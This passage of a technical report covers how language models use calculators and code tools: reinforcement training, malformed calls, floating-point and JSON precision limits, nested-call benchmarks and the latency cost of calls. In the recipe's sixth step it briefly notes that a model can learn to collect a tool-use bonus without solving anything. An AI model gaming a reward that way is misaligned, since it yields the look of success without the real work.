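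In the reinforcement stage, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. An attempt earns r = 1 if its final answer is correct and r = −1 if not. Training then compares each attempt with its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so the correct attempts get A = 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely, including the calls in them, and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, A is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the problem. The score also has no penalty for calls, which leads to the overuse described earlier.

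Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* that giving Python to models that already reasoned well in words made them perform worse. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, Qwen3-30B-Thinking fell from 66.0% to 58.0% when it could run code, although it made almost no calls.

In one example of a badly placed call, the model had to count arrangements. It reasoned in words and got 2,420 / 32 = 75.625, which can't be a count. It then made a single call to check the result, but its code contained the same wrong assumptions, and an integer division dropped the fraction. The model answered 75 instead of the correct 88.

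Their recipe has six steps, most of which they tested on Qwen3-4B:

1. *Choose a teacher whose style the model can copy.* Two large models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, solved competition problems about equally well. The former wrote many short pieces of code that built on earlier results, and the latter wrote long programs and made no call on a third of the problems. A small model that learned from GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate, and its answers were about half as long.
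2. *Choose problems where the tool matters.* They kept those that the teacher solved much more often with code than without. On HMMT, a student competition run by Harvard and MIT, the small model then scored 75.0%, against 69.6% with randomly chosen problems.
3. *Mix in solutions without tools.* After training only on solutions with code, the model's accuracy without a tool fell from 54.3% to 34.1% on BeyondAIME. It wrote programs anyway, invented their output, and ran out of space in 44% of its answers. A mixture brought accuracy back to 49.0%.
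4. *Drop very long solutions.* Removing those over 16,000 tokens raised the HMMT score with tools from 78.3% to 82.5%.
5. *Stop the example stage in time.* The models picked up the format of calls early, useful calls later, and the teacher's quirks last. For the 30-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning collapsed when it started after one pass through the examples, and again after 16 passes. It worked after eight. Cheng and colleagues chose the moment by tracking the length of answers and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.
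6. *Reward only the final answer, on hard problems.* They gave no bonus for making calls, because a model can learn to collect such a bonus without solving anything. Olympiad-level problems gave it a reason to use code. They updated the model once per batch of attempts and then collected new ones, since four updates per batch made training collapse.

Over five competition sets, the small model's average rose from 58.2% without tools to 72.2% with them, and the larger model's from 67.1% to 81.9%. On AIME 2025, they reached 96.7% and 99.2%. Some of the improvement remained when the trained models were tested without Python. They averaged 61.7% and 72.8%, which leaves 10.5 and 9.1 points for the tool itself.

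Exact arithmetic explains only part of that gain. Cheng and colleagues had another model classify the solutions by what the code was for, and it was used more often to explore small cases or search through possibilities than to calculate precisely. A developer who only needs correct invoices will probably see smaller gains.

Other models may need different examples. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that stronger models more often checked intermediate results, revised failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. They added examples of these strategies to an existing recipe. Accuracy improved in two of three models, including a 10.7% gain in Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning, but Qwen3-8B did worse than with the ordinary examples.

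### Calls in the wrong format

A call can have the right numbers and still fail because the harness can't accept its format. In July 2026, Ronacher reported a similar failure in Pi, a harness for programming with language models. Pi's file-editing tool takes a list of edits, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, both new at the time, sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `cost`. The two proper fields were correct in the calls he inspected, but Pi rejected the calls and prompted the model to retry. Older Claude models did not add nonexistent fields.

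The fault depended heavily on the preceding context. It never appeared in a fresh conversation with one request. When Ronacher continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time, and removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the rate. If each retry failed independently at 20%, an edit would take 1.25 attempts on average. But a retry starts from nearly the same text as the failed attempt, so failures may well come in runs.

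Ronacher suspects that training causes the fault. Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, uses a flatter format for edits, silently drops unknown fields and accepts alternative names for expected ones. If Anthropic trains its models in a similar harness, a slightly malformed call would still complete the task and earn the reward, so training would never discourage the extra field. This is a guess, because Anthropic has not published its training process. Ronacher did not see the fault in the OpenAI Codex models he tested, but other explanations would also fit that result.

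Gemini users have described a related problem in *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason happens too frequently with vertex AI*, a thread on Google's developer forum. One of them traced it to the model writing Python code where the format required structured data, mostly when the arguments were long strings or lists of objects. He nearly eliminated the errors with several measures, including an instruction to write the function's name exactly as defined. These are individual reports and don't give a general error rate.

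The harness can catch a malformed call by checking it after the model has written it and sending back an error, which adds a round trip. Alternatively, the software that runs the model can block any token that would break the format. After `"b": 19223`, for example, it could allow another digit or a closing bracket but not a comma and a new field. Anthropic offers this as a strict mode, and turning it on removed the fault in Ronacher's tests. The company limits how complicated a tool's definition can be in that mode, which he thinks is why Claude Code doesn't use it.

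Strict mode enforces only the format, so the call with 47,332 in place of 47,323 would pass. A calculator also needs strict mode less than a file editor does, because its arguments are short and flat. For the invoice in the previous section, a tool that takes one formula as text avoids the nested list of items, quantities and prices that seems to cause most of the trouble. The harness then has to check the formula, because strict mode treats it as ordinary text and would accept one with a missing bracket.

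### When the calculator is inexact

So far we have treated the calculator as exact, but ordinary software is exact only for some numbers. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. The Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* explains that computers store fractions in binary, and that 1/10 has no finite binary form, just as 1/3 has no finite decimal one. The machine stores the nearest value it can represent, 3602879701896397 / 2⁵⁵, which is slightly more than 0.1. Python displays this as 0.1, so the difference stays hidden until it affects the result of a calculation.

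Each operation adds an error of at most about one part in 2⁵³, or one in nine million billion, which is harmless for most purposes if the program rounds the final result. Trouble arises in a few situations that a model can easily create when it writes code:

- *Testing for equality.* The comparison `0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 == 0.3` gives `False`. A program that uses such a test to decide what to do next takes the wrong branch without any warning. Python's `math.isclose` function compares approximately.
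- *Rounding money.* Python rounds 2.675 to 2.67, because the stored value is slightly below 2.675. An accountant would write 2.68.
- *Adding large numbers that nearly cancel.* The Python documentation has an example with six numbers, two of them beyond 100 trillion in size, whose true sum is about 0.0000000000008. Adding them one after another gives −0.005, in which no digit is right.

Python's `decimal` module calculates in base ten, which suits invoices, and its `fractions` module keeps values such as 1/3 exact. Both can give inexact results if the input is already rounded. `Decimal("0.1")`, with the number as text, is exactly one tenth, while `Decimal(0.1)` keeps the rounding error of the binary value.

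Large whole numbers can also lose precision when the harness reads the call. Tool calls usually travel as JSON, the text format with curly brackets in the earlier example. A JSON number can have any number of digits, but many programs that read JSON store every number in the same binary format as fractions, with 53 bits of precision. Bray (2017) states in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, the official standard, that programs will agree exactly on whole numbers only up to 2⁵³ − 1, or 9,007,199,254,740,991. A harness with this limit reads 9,007,199,254,740,993 as 9,007,199,254,740,992, even if the model wrote every digit correctly.

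The product of 482,915,037,264 and 739,208,451,683 from the previous section exceeds this limit when the calculator returns it. The format can represent both factors exactly, but their product has 24 digits, and at that size the format can represent only multiples of 67,108,864. If a harness handles the result as an ordinary JSON number, the result can be off by more than 33 million even if the calculator was exact, and the model would copy a number whose last eight digits are unreliable.

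For larger numbers, an earlier standard by Bray (2015) recommends sending them as text. The call then contains the digits in quotation marks, as in `"a": "482915037264"`, and the result comes back the same way. The function has to convert the text into a type that holds whole numbers of any length, such as Python's ordinary integers. It also has to avoid dividing with Python's `/`, which returns a floating-point number even when the result is whole, so `9007199254740993 / 1` gives 9007199254740992.0. The `//` operator keeps whole numbers exact but discards any remainder, so the program should check that the remainder is zero before relying on the result.

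## Calculations that need the result of an earlier call

In many calculations, each step after the first needs the result of the one before. Suppose an artist wants to paint a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet wide. The poster's area is 3.4 × 3.4 = 11.56 square feet, and half of that is 5.78. Dividing 5.78 by π gives 1.8398, and the square root of 1.8398 is 1.3564, so the radius should be about 1.36 feet.

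With tools that do one operation each, this takes four calls. The last three are nested calls, since each needs the result of the one before. When the model writes a nested call, it may not yet know the earlier result it needs.

Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024), in *NESTFUL*, tested how well models deal with this, and the poster is one of their problems. In their main test, a model has to write the whole chain of calls before any of them runs. It gives each call a label and uses the label wherever a later call needs the result, so `$var_0.result$` stands for whatever the first call returns:

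| Label | Function | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| `var_0` | `square_area` | 3.4 |
| `var_1` | `divide` | `$var_0.result$` and 2 |
| `var_2` | `divide` | `$var_1.result$` and π |
| `var_3` | `sqrt` | `$var_2.result$` |

The harness runs the first call and stores the result, 11.56, under `var_0`. When it reaches the second call, it replaces `$var_0.result$` with 11.56, and it continues this way until the last call returns 1.3564.

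The model never has to copy an intermediate number, but it can refer to the wrong one. If the last call used `var_1` instead of `var_2`, the harness would take the square root of 5.78 and return 2.4042. The call would be valid, so no error message would appear, even though a circle with that radius would be wider than the poster.

### How errors build up along a chain

Small error rates build up along a chain of calls, as they did over the seven steps of the invoice. If each call is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that every call is right is 77% for five calls, 60% for ten, and 36% for 20.

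Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, measured how quickly the accuracy of real models drops. They generated functions with meaningless names, such as `func_yep`, each returning one number. To find a target value, the model had to work out from the input and output types which functions needed the results of others. A function that received a wrong input returned a random number and no error message.

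GPT-5 found the target in 72.5% of the tasks that needed five calls, 38.2% of those that needed ten and 15.0% of those that needed 20. If every call had the same independent chance of error, doubling the number of calls would square the success rate. Squaring 72.5% gives 53%, which is higher than the actual score with ten calls, but squaring 38.2% gives 15%, which matches the score with 20. Under the same assumption, the scores with ten and 20 calls both correspond to calls that are right about 91% of the time. Arithmetic should be easier than this, because models are already trained on what `divide` and `sqrt` do.

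How the calls depend on each other also matters. In tasks with ten calls, GPT-5 succeeded almost 90% of the time when the other nine results all went straight into the final call, but less than 30% of the time when the longest chain had four to eight links. On *TRAJECT-Bench*, a 2025 test of tool use, accuracy also fell as tasks needed more tools, with most of the drop between short and medium-length sequences.

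Maekawa and colleagues also sorted the faulty calls by cause. GPT-5 never called a nonexistent function or gave the wrong number of arguments. In 79.6% of its faulty calls it used a value it had not yet obtained, and in the rest it used a wrong value. The researchers then changed the functions so that each returned all the values found so far along with its own result. This added no new information, but GPT-5's success rate on five-call tasks rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. The harness around a calculator could likewise add a line such as "poster area 11.56, half of it 5.78" to each result.

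Planning backwards can also help. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (Song, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions like those a bank's or an airline's chatbot receives, with up to 115 functions to choose from. GPT-4o chose the right calls for 97.8% of questions that needed one call, 91.4% of those that needed several independent calls, and 61.1% of those where some arguments depended on earlier results. The last group had only 85 questions, and some were also deliberately ambiguous, so nesting was not the only difficulty.

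Song and colleagues then had the model start with the call that would give the final answer, check which of its arguments were missing, find a call to supply each one, and repeat. For the poster, the model would start with the square root, identify the circle's area divided by π as the missing argument, and work back to the width of 3.4 feet. On the dependent questions, GPT-4o's score for choosing calls rose from 61.1% to 89.4%, and its score when the arguments also had to be correct rose from 38.8% to 72.9%. GPT-4o mini improved almost as much at choosing calls, but gained only about 12 points when the arguments also had to be correct.

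### NESTFUL scores from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4

Basu and colleagues took 1,415 of their problems from the MathQA collection of maths word problems. Together these use 40 functions, and each needs 5.1 calls on average. The other 446 problems use 881 general programming functions, such as one that rotates a list, and each needs 2.1 calls on average. The researchers ran each reference chain and kept a maths problem only if its chain reproduced the recorded answer.

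The two main scores measure whether a model gets the right answer and whether it makes the exact sequence of calls. The answer is right if all the calls run and the last result exactly matches the reference. The sequence is exact if the functions and arguments also match the reference. A model that multiplied 3.4 by 3.4 instead of calling `square_area` would get the right answer but not the exact sequence, so the right-answer score matters more to a developer.

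GPT-4o did best, getting 60% of answers and 28% of call sequences exactly right. The leading models solved around 75% of problems when only one call depended on another, but success fell sharply when the chain had two or more links. They also had more trouble when a call needed the results of two others than when it needed one. Some of the drop on longer chains may come from the subject of the problems rather than the length of the chain. Every programming problem has at least two calls and the average is 2.1, so nearly all have exactly two, and the longer chains must be almost entirely maths problems.

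GPT-4o is now an old model. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives*, ran the same test on models from early 2026. In each case the prompt contained three worked examples:

| Model | Right answer | Exact sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 42% |

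An improvement of eight points is small for a year and a half of progress. The notation is more likely to be holding these models back than the maths, since even the slightly older GPT-5.2 rarely misses a school problem with several steps. Basu and colleagues found that models mixed up labels and ignored the descriptions of what each function returns. A maths function puts its output in a field named `result`, but a programming function may use one named `output_0`. In the second case, a model that writes `$var_1.result$` out of habit refers to a field that doesn't exist. The scoring is also strict, so a model that uses 3.14 for π and gets a radius of 1.3567 instead of 1.3564 would presumably be marked wrong.

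Jin and colleagues also built a system that reached 79% with an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. One copy of the model acts as planner and breaks the question into steps, another works out the arguments for each call, a third runs the tool, and a fourth checks every result and sends failures back to the planner. This checking accounts for most of the score. With one worked example in the prompt, the system got 33% right when it could not revise its plan, 49% with one revision, 68% with two and 75% with three. The commercial models seem to have had only one attempt, so the comparison favours the smaller system and is better evidence for checking and retrying than for using a small model.

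### Small models and repeated layers

Small models on their own do much worse. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compares ordinary models with looped ones, which run their internal state through the same layers several times before writing each token. This adds computation without adding parameters.

The best NESTFUL score came from Ouro-2.6B, a looped model that got 37.1% of answers right after fine-tuning on examples of tool calls. Ouro-1.4B got 19.1%. Most of the ordinary models, with up to 8 billion parameters, scored between 6% and 35%. Three versions of Qwen3 scored zero, both overall and on naming functions, probably because they failed to produce readable calls. Comparisons with those versions therefore overstate the looped models' advantage.

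Qwen3-8B's mistakes were mostly in how it fitted the calls together. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on naming the right functions but got only 34.5% of the answers right.

In one of the problems, the model must turn the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] into a string of numbers separated by spaces, then replace the spaces with underscores. With one pass through its layers, Ouro-1.4B called a made-up function and left out the second call. With two passes it wrote both calls, but the first used a made-up function, and it referred to that function's output as `$var1.result$`. With three passes it chose the right functions and wrote the correct reference, `$var1.output_0$`.

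Popescu and colleagues also ran the same trained models with different numbers of passes, and the share of right answers rose with the number of passes. This is the clearest evidence that the loops help, because no ordinary model exists with the same original training as Ouro. But four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much computation as one pass through 10 billion, and Qwen3-8B came within three points of Ouro-2.6B with a single pass. So looping does not yet have a clear advantage over a larger ordinary model for a developer choosing a small model to run chains of calls.

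### Planning all the calls at once

A small model can learn to use labels through training. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) let a model write several dependent calls in one turn. An argument such as `"$1.events[0].id"` stands for part of the result of call 1. The calls otherwise keep their usual format, so existing harness code can still parse them.

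The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on simulated office tasks, such as finding and moving a meeting. On tasks like those in its training, its success rate rose from 53% to 99%. On new kinds of task, with irrelevant tools added, it rose from 52% to 81%. The model also wrote about a third as much text as before. The training also covered other behaviors, such as asking before deleting anything, so the gains can't all be attributed to labels.

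In this format, a label can pick out part of an earlier result but can't calculate with it. Halving 11.56 still takes its own call, so the poster problem still takes four calls. The model also commits to the whole plan before it sees any result.

### Making one call at a time

A model can instead make one call, read the result and then write the next call. Basu and colleagues tested this with ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and calls. For the poster, the model would see 11.56 and then write a call that divides 11.56 by 2. It needs no labels, but it has to copy each number correctly and needs a separate round trip for every step. These are the shares of right answers on NESTFUL:

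| Model | All calls planned at once | One call at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer2.0-7B | 16% | 7% |
| AgentLM-13B | 0% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 46% |

Reading each result before making the next call helped Mixtral a great deal, DeepSeek a little, and Hammer not at all. The comparison was uneven, because the planning prompt contained one worked example and the ReAct prompt had none. With three examples, DeepSeek-V3 got 60% right by planning every call at once, well above its ReAct score. Basu and colleagues also noticed that the stronger models sometimes worked out a result themselves instead of calling the function. The answer can still be right, but it then depends on the model's own arithmetic, which the calculator was supposed to replace.

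Toolformer could not chain calls even in this way because, as Schick and colleagues explain, its training text contained no chained calls. Its calculator also had no square root, so the model could not have solved the poster problem even by putting all the earlier steps into one formula.

### Writing one program for the whole calculation

With a code interpreter, the model can write all four steps as one program:

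```
import math
poster = 3.4 ** 2
circle = poster / 2
radius = math.sqrt(circle / math.pi)
print(radius)
```

The program prints a radius of about 1.3564 in a single call, so no calls need to be nested. The variables `poster` and `circle` serve the same purpose as the labels. Models are trained on enormous amounts of code that uses variables, but the NESTFUL notation is new to them. A calculator that accepts formulas can also get the result in one call, with `sqrt(3.4^2 / 2 / pi)`.

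A program also catches some mistakes that a chain of calls lets through. GPT-5's most common error in the tests by Maekawa and colleagues was using a value before obtaining it. If a Python program uses a variable before assigning it a value, Python stops with an error, and the model can try again. Python doesn't catch the mistake if the model invents a number or uses the wrong variable. For example, taking the square root of `circle` without dividing by π gives 2.4042 in a program too.

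In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared having a model make ordinary tool calls with having it write a Python script that called the same functions. They tested 14 models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 52 tasks with chains of two to 20 calls.

| Model | Separate calls | One program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.8% | 94.2% |
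| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1% | 40.4% |

Of the 14 models, six did better with programs, seven did worse and one did equally well. GPT-4.1 did so badly because Python rejected its script, which had the two characters `\n` where it needed a real line break. Without GPT-4.1, the average is 88.8% with programs and 87.1% with separate calls, a difference too small to mean much with 52 tasks. Patel and colleagues report a larger gap, 18.8 points in favour of programs, for chains of 12 or more calls, but only ten of the tasks had 13 or more calls.

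The test also gives programs an advantage that has little to do with linking calls. Its functions only return the arguments they received, without calculating anything. In one task, the model has to find the circumference of a circle with a radius of 7 and use it as the side of a square. The circumference function returns 7, so the model has to get 43.98 some other way. A script can calculate `2 * math.pi * 7`, but a model that makes separate calls has to do the multiplication unaided. Longer chains can require more of these calculations. The result is still useful for this report because it shows that a model with Python often doesn't need the separate functions.

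### What a code interpreter leaves unsolved

Ben Slama and Armetta listed nested calls as a drawback of delegating arithmetic. This problem largely disappears when the whole formula is known in advance and the model can write it as one program. Most everyday arithmetic is like this, including the earlier poster and invoice examples. The problem remains for a model that has only a fixed list of single-operation tools, which is the setup they tested.

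A calculation can also need more than one call when some of the numbers come from elsewhere. For example, an invoice may be in euros when the customer wants the total in dollars. If the exchange rate comes from a separate service, the program can't finish until that service replies, and a sandboxed code interpreter may be unable to contact it. The model then has to look up the rate in one call and write it into the program in another, and it can miscopy the rate.

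Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a way around this. The developer lets Claude's code call a tool. The program pauses at the call, the harness supplies the result, and the program continues. The number goes into a variable without passing through the model's text. The developer can't combine this with the strict mode that keeps calls in the right format, so calls can again contain malformed arguments.

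Some chains of calls can't become a program because the next step depends on a judgement about the last result. For example, an odd figure in a set of accounts might be a typing error or a real payment, and the model has to look at it before deciding what to add up. Anthropic lists such work as a poor fit for its method, since the model has to read each result anyway. *ToolCoder* (2025), a framework that plans a whole task as code, has a similar limitation. Its plans are efficient but don't adapt well when conditions change partway through.

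A program can also hide an intermediate result that should raise doubt. If the artist wanted the circle to cover 80% of the poster, its area would be 9.248 square feet. Its radius would be 1.7157 feet, more than half the poster's width, so the circle would not fit. A program that calculated the paint needed and printed only that amount would return a plausible number. A model making one call at a time would receive the radius and could notice the problem. The simplest remedy is for the program to print its intermediate values along with the answer, or to stop with an error if the radius exceeds 1.7 feet.

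## The time and computing cost of a call

Writing the poster calculation as one program instead of four calls removes three round trips. The time saved depends on how long a round trip takes, and with a calculator almost none of that time is spent on the arithmetic. The delay comes from writing the call, sending it and its result over the network, running the function, and resuming. A hosted calculator adds another network trip, from the harness to the service. To resume, the model's server waits until it has room for the longer text, processes whatever it no longer has in memory, and generates the answer.

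A call also saves the time the model would have spent writing out the working. It is faster overall only if that saving exceeds the delay the call adds.

### How long the calculation takes

A bare calculator call takes well under a millisecond. Abhyankar, He and colleagues (2024), in *InferCept*, timed a calculator on school maths problems at 0.09 milliseconds per call in their results table and 0.2 in their text. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EffGen*, measured 0.07 milliseconds. In their tests, a Python program in a sandbox took a median of 28 milliseconds, and 95% of runs finished within 41. Starting Python accounts for some of that time. In *Executing as You Generate* (2026), the overhead was about one millisecond per call when a Python process stayed open between calls.

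Reaching a tool over the internet takes far longer than running it. *Held While Waiting* (2026) measured a median wait of 0.97 seconds for 30 requests to two public web addresses used as stand-ins for tools. The median for 50 requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.23 seconds. Those replies were capped at between 48 and 1,536 tokens, so a 30-token calculator call should come back sooner.

In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) ran Toolformer on maths problems with Wolfram Alpha, a hosted calculator. The model's own processing took about 88% of the total time on one machine and 77% on another with a faster GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models. If the calls to Wolfram Alpha took the rest of the time, their share rose from about 12% to 23%, because a faster GPU does not shorten the wait for an outside server.

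Some published times for Python tools are much longer. In *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), the Python tool took 5.48 seconds on average with GPT-4o and 52.94 seconds with DeepSeek-R1. These times cover a whole loop in which the model reasons, runs a program, reads the errors and repairs the code. Scientific programs also run longer than a multiplication, but the nearly tenfold gap between the two models comes mostly from how much debugging they do. *TraceLab* (2026) reports an average of 16.8 seconds per tool call for coding agents, which are models that write and test software over many steps. That average includes calls that start another agent or wait for a person's answer. The median for Claude's shell commands was below one second.

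In most measurements, model processing takes up the bulk of the running time. Its share was 71% to 98% across the benchmarks in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026). In *DynAMO* (2026), the model and the software coordinating it took 91% of the time, even with delays of 0.8 to 2.5 seconds per tool call. The model's share should be even higher with a local calculator.

### Why a pause can make the model read everything again

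A model's server handles text in two phases. In *prefill*, it reads the existing text, processing many tokens at once. For each token it computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which the model uses to refer back to that token later, and stores them in the *key-value cache*. In *decode*, it writes new text one token at a time, and for each new token it has to load the keys and values of the whole text so far. Prefill speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU calculates, and decode speed on how fast it moves data from memory. Each new token therefore takes longer to write as the conversation grows.

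A tool call ends the model's output, and much serving software treats the request as finished. If other requests are waiting, the software discards the cache to free memory. When the tool's result arrives a moment later, the server must prefill the whole text again, including the question, the tool descriptions and everything the model has written.

Abhyankar and colleagues found that the model made an average of 3.75 calculator calls per school problem, and that the text was about 1,400 tokens long at each call. Discarding the cache every time would mean rereading about 5,300 tokens per problem, for calculations that take less than a millisecond in total. In a mixed workload that also included chats with people and image generation, 37% to 40% of the model's processing time went on such rereading. Pauses in those two tasks last many seconds, so the figure doesn't apply directly to calculators.

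The server can keep the cache on the GPU during the pause, but this leaves less memory for other requests. When Abhyankar and colleagues did this for every kind of pause, paused requests occupied nearly half the memory more than 60% of the time. The server can also copy the cache to the computer's ordinary memory and load it back, so the model doesn't have to read the text again. However, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continuum* that the returning request still has to wait for other requests to make room on the GPU, and it may wait again after every call.

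### Comparing a call with written working

Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) combine reading and writing into one measure in *Beyond Accuracy: Unveiling Inefficiency Patterns in Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. Its unit is the cost of reading one token:

cost = Σᵢ (Pᵢ + γ × Lᵢ × Dᵢ)

The sum runs over the model's turns. Pᵢ is the number of tokens the model reads in turn i, Lᵢ is the length of the text when the model starts writing, and Dᵢ is the number of tokens it writes. The coefficient γ is the cost of loading one stored token from the cache, relative to reading one token of text.

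γ depends on the model and the GPU. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 62.4 billion for Qwen3-32B. Writing a token means loading 163,840 bytes of cache for every token already in the text. An Nvidia H100 GPU can do about 756 operations in the time it takes to load one byte, so each stored token costs the equivalent of 124 million operations. Dividing 124 million by 62.4 billion gives γ = 0.002.

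Suppose a model with this γ must compute one product after a 1,000-token conversation. It can write 200 tokens of working and answer, or it can write a 30-token call, receive a 10-token result and write a 30-token answer.

| Route | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written working, no tool | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Tool call, cache lost | 1,000 + 1,040 | 60 + 62 | 2,162 |
| Tool call, cache kept | 1,000 + 10 | 60 + 62 | 1,132 |

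A call takes about 50% more computing than the working if the cache is lost, because the server reads the conversation twice. When the cache is kept, the server reads only the 10 new tokens, and the call takes less computing than the working. The call breaks even at about 581 tokens of working if the cache is lost and 66 if it is kept.

These break-even points barely change in longer conversations. At 10,000 tokens, the break-even with a lost cache is 562 tokens, because the resources needed for reading and writing grow in proportion. The break-even depends much more on γ, since a call that loses the cache has to save at least 1/γ tokens of writing, which is 500 for Qwen3-32B on an H100. On the newer H200, which loads data faster, Su and colleagues put γ at 0.46 times its H100 value, which raises the break-even to nearly 1,200 tokens.

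A developer can compare these thresholds with the length of actual working. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, note that a program takes a few dozen tokens whatever the size of the calculation, while written working gets longer as the calculation grows. At only five tokens each, the 144 single-digit products in a 12-digit multiplication would take 720 tokens, before any addition. Even 5,000 tokens, the low end of the range that Kreitner and colleagues give for a reasoning model's working, would come to 11,000 units in the example, about five times as much as a call with a lost cache.

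The formula somewhat underestimates the work of writing. It uses the length of the text at the start of each turn, but the text grows as the model writes. Counting that growth lowers the break-even from 581 tokens to about 470. The formula also leaves out the work of loading the model's parameters for each new token, and including it should lower the break-even further. A developer who rents a model pays by the token instead. If a written token costs four times as much as one read, the ratio Su and colleagues give for GPT-4o, and the provider offers no discount for cached text, the break-even is 320 tokens.

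### How well the formula predicts time

Su and colleagues tested the formula on DeepSeek-V3.2, running on eight H200 GPUs with 256 requests at once. The questions required web searches, web pages and Python. The formula's results had a correlation of 0.93 with the time the model took, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The number of tokens the model wrote had a correlation of −0.38 with time, so turns with more writing tended to be faster. This is probably because models write most in their early turns, when the text they have to process is still short.

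Output tokens are a weak comparison, though, because they leave out what the model reads. Total tokens had a correlation of 0.63, and costs based on commercial prices had correlations between 0.68 and 0.76. The test also seems smaller than the paper's stated sample of 100. The paper reports a p-value of 0.26 for the −0.38 correlation, which is what about 11 data points would produce. With 100 points, the p-value would be about 0.0001.

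The measured times exclude running the tools and sending data over the network. The omitted time is very small for a calculator running alongside the model, but for a hosted service a developer has to add something like the 0.97 seconds in *Held While Waiting*.

### Four wasteful patterns

Su and colleagues also describe four ways models waste computation when they use tools. They measured each with a model and a test that showed it especially clearly, so the shares below are not typical rates.

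| Pattern | Model and test | Share of answers | Cost relative to answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a finished answer | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, maths problems | 81% | 1.77 times |
| Mixing tools | DeepSeek-V3.1, questions from many subjects | 59% | 2.42 times |
| Lack of practice with the tool | Qwen2.5-72B, competition maths | 33% | 2.15 times |
| Calls in the wrong format | Tongyi-DeepResearch, factual questions | 100% | no answers to compare |

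Checking a finished answer matters most for arithmetic. The model works out the result in words and then runs a program to confirm it, so it uses computing for both steps. In the example above, writing 200 tokens of working and then making the call would take 2,774 units with a lost cache, almost exactly twice as many as the working alone. A check can catch a mistake, but calling the calculator before writing any working gives the same exact product with less computing.

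Lack of practice also affects simple calculations. Qwen2.5-7B once wrote a correct Python expression for the number it needed but left out the `print` command, so the tool returned nothing. The model wasted a full round trip and then answered from its own working. Calls in the wrong format also waste round trips. Tongyi-DeepResearch had learned to call a tool named `search`, and it failed when the same tool was named `google_search_tool`.

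The evidence on mixing tools is weaker. DeepSeek-V3.1 moved between web searches and Python without being clearly more accurate than other models. But every model in that test was instructed to gather data from the web, calculate with Python and verify the answer with both, so DeepSeek was partly following instructions. In all four patterns, the answers that took more time or computing may also have been to harder questions.

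### Running the calculator close to the model

*ThunderAgent* (2026) describes light local tools as having fairly stable delays, while the delays of tools that depend on remote services fluctuate because of network conditions and request limits. Running a calculator locally instead of through a hosted service removes nearly all of the execution delay, because the calculation itself is so fast.

The distance between the calculator and the model's server still matters. In *Held While Waiting*, a message took about 0.2 seconds to travel to the model's server and back. A developer who rents a model and runs the calculator on an office computer waits for such a trip on every call, even if the multiplication takes 0.07 milliseconds. The delay almost disappears if the developer runs both the model and the calculator, or if the provider runs the code on its own servers, as Anthropic does with its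 code-execution tool. Software that controls the model directly can insert the result mid-sentence, as Toolformer's did, and keep the cache because the request never ends.

*Executing as You Generate* tests another technique, which is to start running a program before the model has finished writing it. This helps with programs that take seconds to run, but it saves little time on a calculator call, which runs almost instantly.

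### Keeping the cache during the pause

Continuum keeps the cache on the GPU for a limited time after a tool call. It sets the limit using past running times of the same tool, balancing the reading and queueing this avoids against the memory it takes up. If the result arrives in time, the model continues at once; otherwise, Continuum frees the memory. On coding and web-search tasks, this cut delays by a factor of 1.12 to 3.66 compared with earlier systems.

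The limit matters because even trivial tools are sometimes slow. *Continuum* analysed recordings in which the slowest 10% of `cd` commands, which only change the current folder, accounted for 94.1% of the total time spent on `cd`. *SAGA* (2026) uses a simpler rule. It keeps the cache long enough for an expected 95% of calls to that type of tool to finish, and shortens the period once the cache fills more than 70% of the GPU's memory.

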